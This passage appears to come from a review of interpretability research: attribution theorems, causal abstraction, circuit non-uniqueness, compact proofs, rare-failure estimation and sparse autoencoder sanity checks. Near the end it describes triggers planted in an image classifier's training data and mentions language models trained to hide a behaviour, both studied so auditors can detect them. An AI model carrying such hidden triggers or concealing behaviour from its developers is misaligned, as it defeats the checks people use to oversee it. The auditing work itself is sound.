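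The proof requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of x, and a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough, and larger networks can bend in more ways, so the result applies to them too. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few values.

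A worst case may be rare in practice, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used SHAP and integrated gradients to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Both methods were close to guessing in almost every test. People do rely on such scores. In one study of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

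The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For a small enough neighbourhood, it can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a feature. In the experiments, gradients and two related local methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tables of data, though no method did on images.

Simply querying the model also works. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of ε within a distance δ, then n random queries succeed with probability

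1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for ten.

The theorem is therefore a poor argument for circuits. It counts against two popular shallower methods, but it doesn't apply to an older one or to black-box testing, and mechanistic methods are outside its scope.

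### What makes a mechanistic explanation correct

Causal abstraction is the most developed answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, adapts the idea from the study of causal models to neural networks. On this account, an explanation is an algorithm, which consists of variables and a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. An alignment assigns each variable its own part of the network's activations. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

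Researchers test this with interchange interventions. Take a network that reads four symbols and has to say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being matched or unmatched. One candidate algorithm is

v₁ = (x₁ = x₂),  v₂ = (x₃ = x₄),  y = (v₁ = v₂)

On the base input AABC, v₁ is true and v₂ is false, so y is false. On a second input, ABCC, v₁ is false. If the researcher copies that value of v₁ into the first run, both variables are false and y becomes true. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, overwriting the activations assigned to v₁ with those from the second input, and checks whether the network's output also changes to true. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. An IIA of 1 over all possible swaps means the algorithm fits the network perfectly.

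*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that activation patching can serve as a swap of this kind. In large models, researchers can realistically aim only for an approximate fit. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, the distributed version of the test applies a reversible map φ to the activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and maps back with φ⁻¹. Usually φ is a rotation, which gradient descent adjusts until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this method to the language model Alpaca. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) credits that work with making interchange interventions practical outside small, controlled settings.

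### Several explanations can fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass the field's own tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

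They first looked for circuits that reproduce XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. One neuron can have two readings, depending on which activations a researcher counts as "on". Suppose its activation is a + b, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold for "on" is 0.5, but an AND gate if it is 1.5.

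Starting from the algorithm didn't produce a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each would fit. They found 159 fits in total across the two algorithms, each with an IIA of 1. This count doesn't prove a general theorem, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of uniqueness.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, an exhaustive search was possible only in the last few layers, where it found 3,209 circuits.

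The systems studied here are very different from language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in large models trained on varied data, but think anyone who expects this should show why. The counts may also exaggerate the disagreement, because one working circuit can contain another.

They also ask whether uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can reasonably use any explanation that works, as long as the inputs are like those already tested. But the case for mechanistic methods depends heavily on untested inputs, where two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree.

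### With a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits

The rotation in the distributed test is a restriction, and causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without it. Let N be a network and A any algorithm for the same task. Under five assumptions, there is a reversible map φ for which

IIA(A, N, φ) = 1

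on every swap that real inputs can produce. The assumptions are that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- no layer loses the information that tells two inputs apart;
- every layer can lead to any output, given the right activation;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The proof works because φ can act as an enormous lookup table. Each input produces a distinct activation, so a map of unlimited complexity can identify the input from its activation and encode the values that A's variables would take. After a swap, the inverse map can return an activation that leads to the output A requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond a distinct activation for each input. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

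They showed that it can happen in practice too. Their test task gives a language model a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". With a flexible map, a simple algorithm for the task fitted Pythia language models perfectly even when the models were untrained and had random weights. It also fitted trained models too small to do the task.

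A proof that something exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. In another task, one of the algorithms stayed at an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 50% even with a flexible map, probably because the map still wasn't flexible enough. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the fit collapsed. Testing on unfamiliar inputs therefore helps guard against a false fit.

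Another defence is to restrict φ to linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the task, the fit under a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as it should in a test of real mechanism. However, Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly.

Researchers who use probes have had the same argument over how powerful a probe should be, and they never agreed. A sufficiently powerful probe can memorise its labels and reveal little about the network. Causal abstraction has the same difficulty in the choice of map, even though interventions were supposed to avoid it. Running the distributed test with a rotation relies on much the same assumption about how networks store information as training a linear probe does.

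### When two interpretations are the same

If many explanations fit, it would help to know which ones really differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. With this definition, researchers can ask whether two networks work the same way before they know how either one works.

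Their procedure makes variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged, and then compares activations. The two networks probably work differently if network 1 is consistently closer to its own variants than to network 2, and probably work alike if its variants are no closer than network 2 is. The procedure repeats the comparison starting from network 2 and gives a final score from 0 (different) to 1 (indistinguishable). Sun and Toneva also prove necessary and sufficient conditions that link this kind of similarity to equivalence of interpretation.

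To check the score, they wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01. For the GPT-2 and Pythia model families, the average score on the sentence-completion task with two names was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families.

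These models have up to about 2.8 billion parameters, so this work comes closer to practical scale than the exhaustive searches. If a small model shares its interpretation with a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. But someone must already have found the circuit, because the method requires a list of the parts that lie outside it. The method also measures similarity up to a linear transformation, another choice that favours linear encoding.

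### Proofs that use an explanation

An explanation can also earn trust by making something easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. For each transformer M they wanted a guaranteed lower bound b on its accuracy:

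average accuracy of M over all inputs ≥ b

Such a proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is the calculation itself, run on M. The compute this calculation takes is the measure of the proof's length.

Brute force treats the model as a black box and runs it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. The shorter proofs use what Gross and colleagues learned about the mechanism. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, whatever the order of the sequence, and copies what it attends to. The intermediate proof uses only part of this account. It shows that if the model is right on certain simplified sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the full sequences. The shortest proofs use the whole account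 and group all numbers well below the maximum. Wherever the account leaves something unexplained, the proofs assume the worst value it could take.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Intermediate, using part of the mechanism | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Short, using the whole mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Short, without one refinement | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

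The intermediate proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and gives up less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. The last two rows show that better understanding can also tighten a bound with the same amount of computation. The refinement doubles the guaranteed accuracy by using the fact that some terms in the model barely depend on one of their inputs. Among the short proofs that approximate the attention pattern by a single direction, the bound also tended to be tighter for transformers where that approximation was more accurate. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

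But the shortest proofs guarantee only 70% accuracy for models that are right 99.9% of the time. The main obstacle is the small part of each matrix that the explanation ignores. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices one by one and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up across layers. That would be a serious problem for a model with dozens of layers, and the models in these experiments have no MLPs. The task also has a precisely defined correct answer, and "honest" and "safe" are much harder to define.

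### Estimating rare failures from structure

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case bounds in favour of estimates for the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group that funded their work, has made such estimates its main programme. The goal, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), is to estimate how often a model M would cause a catastrophe,

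E[C(M(x))]

where x is a random input and C outputs 1 for a catastrophic result and 0 otherwise. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. Sampling is hopeless if catastrophes are rare enough. Suppose C outputs 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to notice. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition separately from about three million samples in total and multiply the results.

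ARC conjectures that structure is always at least as good as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In its first form, it holds that for every network with weights θ there is an explanation π, not much longer than the network itself, from which an estimator G achieves

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)]

in about the time it takes to run 1/ε² samples. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from that many samples. As it stands, π could simply state the answer. ARC therefore requires G to answer a whole family of questions about the network, with a small error on average over a random choice of question.

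The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a model outputs 1 on a hundred sampled inputs, a sampling estimator extrapolates that it always outputs 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator counts those hundred and infers nothing about the rest unless π gives a reason to. This would guard against a model that behaves well only on the inputs its developers try.

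*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proved the first substantial theorem for neural networks. The theorem concerns estimating the average output, over random inputs, of a network with random weights and n neurons per layer. Sampling reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². When ε² is at most of order 1/n², the paper's best method reaches the same error in time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of order n.

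The method describes all the possible activations at a layer with a few summary numbers called cumulants, and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. The first cumulants are averages, and the second are variances and covariances. Higher ones measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. In a wide random network the neglected terms are small, so tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of order 1/nᴷ.

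The 40-input unit from earlier, which fires on one combination in about 1.1 trillion, shows why the choice of K matters. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who tracked only the mean (20) and variance (10) of the inputs' sum, and assumed a bell curve, would estimate that the unit fires about once in 3 billion cases. This estimate is nearly 400 times too high, but a million samples would almost certainly include no firings and so give an estimate of zero.

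In experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest order tested. For rare events, Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. It estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error under 30%, whereas sampling at such probabilities does worse than guessing zero.

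The theorems do not cover depth, training, or inputs chosen by people, all of which real models have. They also assume polynomial activation functions, although Wu and colleagues expect to remove that condition. Training is the largest gap, because it creates the structure that alignment researchers want to know about. Winer plans to watch training and record structure as it appears, but he says the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still needs the tools to do this and a way to handle realistic inputs. The public contest that ARC launched in 2026 to improve its estimates also concerns random networks.

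### The advantage in principle

Theory supports part of the case for mechanistic methods. Knowledge of a network's structure can reduce the computation needed for a guarantee by a factor of millions, or give a usable estimate for an event too rare to sample. A method that uses only samples can't do this without assuming that unsampled cases resemble the sampled ones.

The advantage depends on accounting for the whole network, including the parts that nobody understands. Gross and colleagues did this by assuming the worst about those parts, and Wu and colleagues did it by relying on random weights. A circuit for one behaviour in a large language model does neither, since it typically leaves out most of the model. The advantage does not depend on human understanding. ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps as hard to read, unlike the readable source code that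 Olah hoped for. The talk *Low probability estimation* offers the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, and this principle can be satisfied without human understanding.

The theorems mainly give reasons for caution about the partial, readable explanations that most researchers produce. Such an explanation may be one of many that fit, and its fit is little evidence that it is right unless the map is simple and the test inputs are new. None of these results shows that such an explanation is more likely to be right than a linear probe that has passed equally strict tests.

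## Checks against networks whose workings are known

Proofs show how an explanation can go wrong, but not how often it does. Measuring that requires a case where the right answer is already known, which is rare for large language models. Researchers can work around this by destroying what a network learned and checking that the explanation changes, or by testing whether a method recovers the computation of a network that they built or fully worked out.

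### Scrambling an image model

The best-known destructive test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a photograph classifier, with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down. After each layer, they redrew the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. This network could only memorise the labels, so it scored above 95% on its training images and no better than chance on new ones. A method that produces much the same maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

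The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to score regions of the image. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

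Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost at once. The formula explains both observations. For a linear model with weights w and a black baseline, pixel i gets a credit of wᵢxᵢ. Random weights scramble the signs, but black pixels still get zero and bright ones tend to get large credits, so the outline survives. The correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but the method passes the test if the signs are kept. Sundararajan and Taly, who helped invent integrated gradients, had answered an earlier paper by Adebayo's group in *A Note about* (2018).

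*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later questioned the test itself. It pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. The map for a random network may therefore highlight the digit, as a correct map for the trained network should, so similar maps prove little. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided BackProp passed because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

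The scoring is also flawed, because maps of pure noise get close to the best possible score, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Noise is never similar to anything, and gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them pass. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured how much the network's output changed, Guided BackProp clearly beat both the gradient and integrated gradients. They also noted that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of sky, the patch can't affect the output whatever the top layers do, so a faithful map should stay dark there.

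The test can expose a method that ignores the network, but it is a poor way to rank methods. The plain gradient passes the test, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to it, yet its maps did worse than Guided BackProp's when the researchers checked them against the network's behaviour.

### Random labels for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for probes that memorise their labels. It leaves the network alone and scrambles the labels. Their probes read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "cat" might be an adverb wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with these labels. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the gap between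 the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are equally accurate, but the MLP can learn almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but clearly lower selectivity, perhaps because a probe can more easily identify the word from layer 1 and memorise its tag.

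The control task assumes, without stating it, that a network cannot encode random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore does not show whether a probe used the property or something else, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, interprets it the same way.

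Researchers now design controls around the specific shortcut they suspect a probe of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched in. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Dismissing a linear probe that has passed such a check as "correlational" understates the evidence for it.

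### Random transformers and random dictionaries

Mechanistic tools have these problems too. Sutter and colleagues found that the interchange test with a flexible map gave a perfect fit on language models with random weights. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had a similar problem.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used the standard automatic score for interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature and then has to recognise, from the description, which marked words activate it. Trained and random models had similar scores, both far above those for a control that replaced every input word with fresh noise.

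The features help to explain the result. In the random models, they typically responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "small". A random network still turns the same word into much the same activation each time, and a description like "fires on the word papers" is easy to verify. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to several different words related to economic development. Heap and colleagues found that features' activity spread more widely over the vocabulary in later layers of the trained models, while the spread stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that were both widely spread and easy to describe.

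Anthropic's researchers had run a smaller version of this check in 2023, on a one-layer model, and had also found many single-word features in the random version. They couldn't make sense of most of that version's other features. According to a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several researchers who work on SAEs accepted the new result but attributed part of it to the scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs find something extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

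In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, intact and randomised part of the SAE. They fixed either its detectors (eᵢ) or its dictionary directions (dᵢ) at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, training could adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

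| SAE | Variance explained | Concept read from one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Detectors fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The middle column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the most relevant feature, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing feature values can, for example, make the model output that Paris is in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French. The SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one.

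The paper's headline comparison uses the best random baseline on each measure, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons per measure, and the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 for reading concepts and 20 for editing. The baselines also learn a good deal, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still contain a new component of length 0.6. But when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which cuts that component to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. An SAE can evidently do well on these measures without finding the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

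Reconstruction error is no more reliable as a guide. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compared SAEs trained from different random starts on a limited compute budget. Their reconstruction error appeared to have leveled off, but their dictionaries were barely more similar to each other than random dictionaries would be.

### A network explained from end to end

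The strongest demonstration of what mechanistic work can achieve is the analysis of a small transformer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The one-layer network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but only much later, and quite suddenly, began to get the other pairs right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

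The mechanism they found uses trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds by combining angles.

1. The embedding, which turns a token into a list of numbers, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2πk/113 for a few whole numbers k. It does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into products, which give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

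   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights score each candidate answer c by

   cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

   which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder.
4. The network adds up these scores over its values of k and picks the highest.

The last step matters because one circle separates the answers poorly. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. Adding a second circle with k = 15 raises the correct score to 2, while the best wrong answer gets about 1.83. This widens the gap about a hundredfold because answers that are close together on one circle are further apart on the other. The trained network used five circles.

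To check the account, Nanda and colleagues tested the formula in step 3 and found that it explained about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies hurt performance, but removing all the others did not. The researchers also used the mechanism to track training, and found that the circuit was forming steadily for thousands of steps while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The jump in accuracy came at the end of this gradual process, and watching only accuracy on new pairs would have given little warning of it.

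This is close to the standard Olah set, in which an explanation is good enough to rebuild the network. But even this account was incomplete. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that modest changes to the architecture led to another algorithm for the same task. It adds the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. Since

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2)cos(w(a + b)/2)

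the size of the result depends on the difference between a and b, and the network's scores become weak for pairs where the first cosine is near zero. Both algorithms start from the same circles. A researcher who examined the embedding and stopped there, or who trained probes to find the circles, could not have told them apart. The step inside the MLP took longer still. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained it for the second algorithm in 2024, showing that the neurons jointly approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one thin rectangle.

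It took several research teams to explain one layer that does one kind of sum. These teams knew exactly what the right output was and could run every possible input, advantages that no one has with a chatbot.

### Transformers built to order

Finding a network's circuit by reverse engineering is slow. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in full. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An MLP writes 1 for each x and 0 for everything else, and an attention head averages those values over the current and earlier positions. For the input "a x b x", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

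ACDC automatically removes a network's connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It recovered the exact circuits of two programs compiled into transformers with Tracr. This was an easy test because Tracr gives each variable its own directions in activation space and leaves most weights at zero, so the networks have no superposition, which is the main obstacle in real models.

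In 2024, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues released InterpBench, a set of more realistic models with known circuits. They chose an algorithm, decided which part of the network should compute each variable, and trained the network to implement the algorithm that way. During training they swapped activations between inputs, as in an interchange intervention, and penalised the network when its output differed from the algorithm's. They also swapped activations outside the intended circuit and penalised any effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained model. On these networks, ACDC located the circuits more accurately than plain attribution patching did.

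Later comparisons favoured faster methods. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes one of the InterpBench models alongside ordinary language models. It sets two tasks. In circuit localisation, a method ranks the network's parts or connections by importance. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked ones, at a series of sizes, and measures

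faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything removed) / (score of full model − score with everything removed)

A method does well if faithfulness is high even for small circuits. In causal variable localisation, the method must find where the model stores a given variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark then changes the variable there and checks whether the output changes as it should.

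The best methods for locating circuits were attribution patching and its relatives, and methods that learn a mask over the network's parts by gradient descent. Supervised methods worked best for locating variables, including the rotation from causal abstraction, which researchers fit to a variable they have already named. SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates of the activations.

These results make the distinction between mechanistic and shallower methods less clear. Attribution patching applies the saliency calculation to a network's internal parts, and its stronger versions average gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does. The supervised methods require researchers to specify the variable in advance, as a probe does. The one tool that might have found variables nobody had specified added nothing on this benchmark.

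*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. Entrants improved circuit localisation by combining several methods and discarding parts whose effects were unstable. They improved variable localisation substantially with non-linear maps, but this gain is harder to interpret because Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can fit any algorithm. The benchmark also includes ordinary language models, for which the correct circuit is not known. A circuit in these models counts as faithful if it reproduces the behaviour, and many circuits can meet that standard, as 85 did in the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues.

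### Triggers planted in an image model

For an auditor, recovering a circuit is usually a step towards finding a fault. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 faults in an image classifier by tampering with its training data. Each was a trigger that made the network choose a particular wrong class. The triggers were small patches such as a smiley face, textures laid over the whole image, or ordinary objects such as a fork.

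The first test gave 16 attribution methods an easy task. Each method received images that already contained a trigger patch, and its map only had to highlight the patch. Most methods did no better than an edge detector. One of the best was also one of the simplest: it covers parts of the image in turn and measures how the output changes.

An auditor normally has no images with the trigger, so Casper and colleagues also tested feature synthesis, which generates images that push the network towards a chosen class. If the class has a trigger, traces of it may appear in the generated images. People who looked at these images and picked the trigger from eight options were right about half the time with the best tools, compared with one time in eight by guessing. Entrants to a 2024 competition on the same benchmark set a new record, but the organisers concluded that helping people to diagnose such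 faults reliably was still difficult.

Feature synthesis is directly relevant to the argument about inputs nobody tried, because it uses gradients to search for such inputs. It found some of the triggers without explaining any internal step. Nobody entered a circuit analysis in the original test, so the results cannot show whether one would have found more triggers. Researchers have since run larger contests of this kind with language models trained to hide a behaviour.

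### From small networks to large ones

These tests can serve as minimum standards because a method that fails on an easy case will usually fail on a hard one, provided the easy case is fair. Guided BackProp failed on images where the correct map happened to resemble the wrong one, but recovered when the task changed.

Success on a small network is weaker evidence because it can disappear when the test changes, as it has with SAEs. In an artificial dataset with 512 features in 256 dimensions, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a ratio closer to that of the dictionaries researchers use on language models. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, two leading SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% and 9% of the features, nearly all of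 them the most frequent. When all features were equally common, each design recovered 3 of the 3,200. Missing the rare features is an especially serious failure for researchers looking for rare and dangerous behaviours.

A simpler design, TopK, did much better on the artificial data, which showed that the task was possible. But on real Gemma activations its advantage disappeared, and partly random versions of it again performed nearly as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its earlier success to the simplified setup. Testing on artificial data alone would have led them to recommend the wrong tool.

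Purpose-built networks are also limited as tests because their makers decide in advance what a correct explanation looks like. The Tracr compiler produces models with one variable per direction and a single route from input to output. A large language model may compute the same thing by several routes at once, or in a form that no existing method can express. The modular-addition network is better evidence on this point because nobody designed its circles. It shows that training can produce a mechanism that people can understand almost completely, but researchers would have to study large models to find out whether much of what they do is like that.

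## Trials of detecting and steering a named concept

Much safety work starts with a property that someone can already name, such as harmful intent or dishonesty. A developer may want to detect it in a model's activations, or to make the model show more or less of it. Researchers can use shallower methods or sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for either task, so they can test both on the same data and compare the scores.

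### Detection on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared detection methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they recorded the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, on the last token of the text. They repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

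The ordinary probes read the activation h directly. The main one was logistic regression, which is a linear probe, and four other standard classifiers competed alongside it. An SAE probe first passes h through a ready-made SAE, selects the k features whose average strength differs most between the yes and no examples, and fits a logistic regression to those features alone:

p = σ(w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ + b), with k = 16 or 128

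The measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

If SAE features are close to the model's own concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to learn spurious patterns in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipping up to half of the labels.

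Trying many SAEs and reporting the best would have inflated the SAE results, so the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then scores it on new data. They tested whether this practitioner does better with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, with no meaningful gain on average. Flipped labels make validation data unreliable, so in that setting the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

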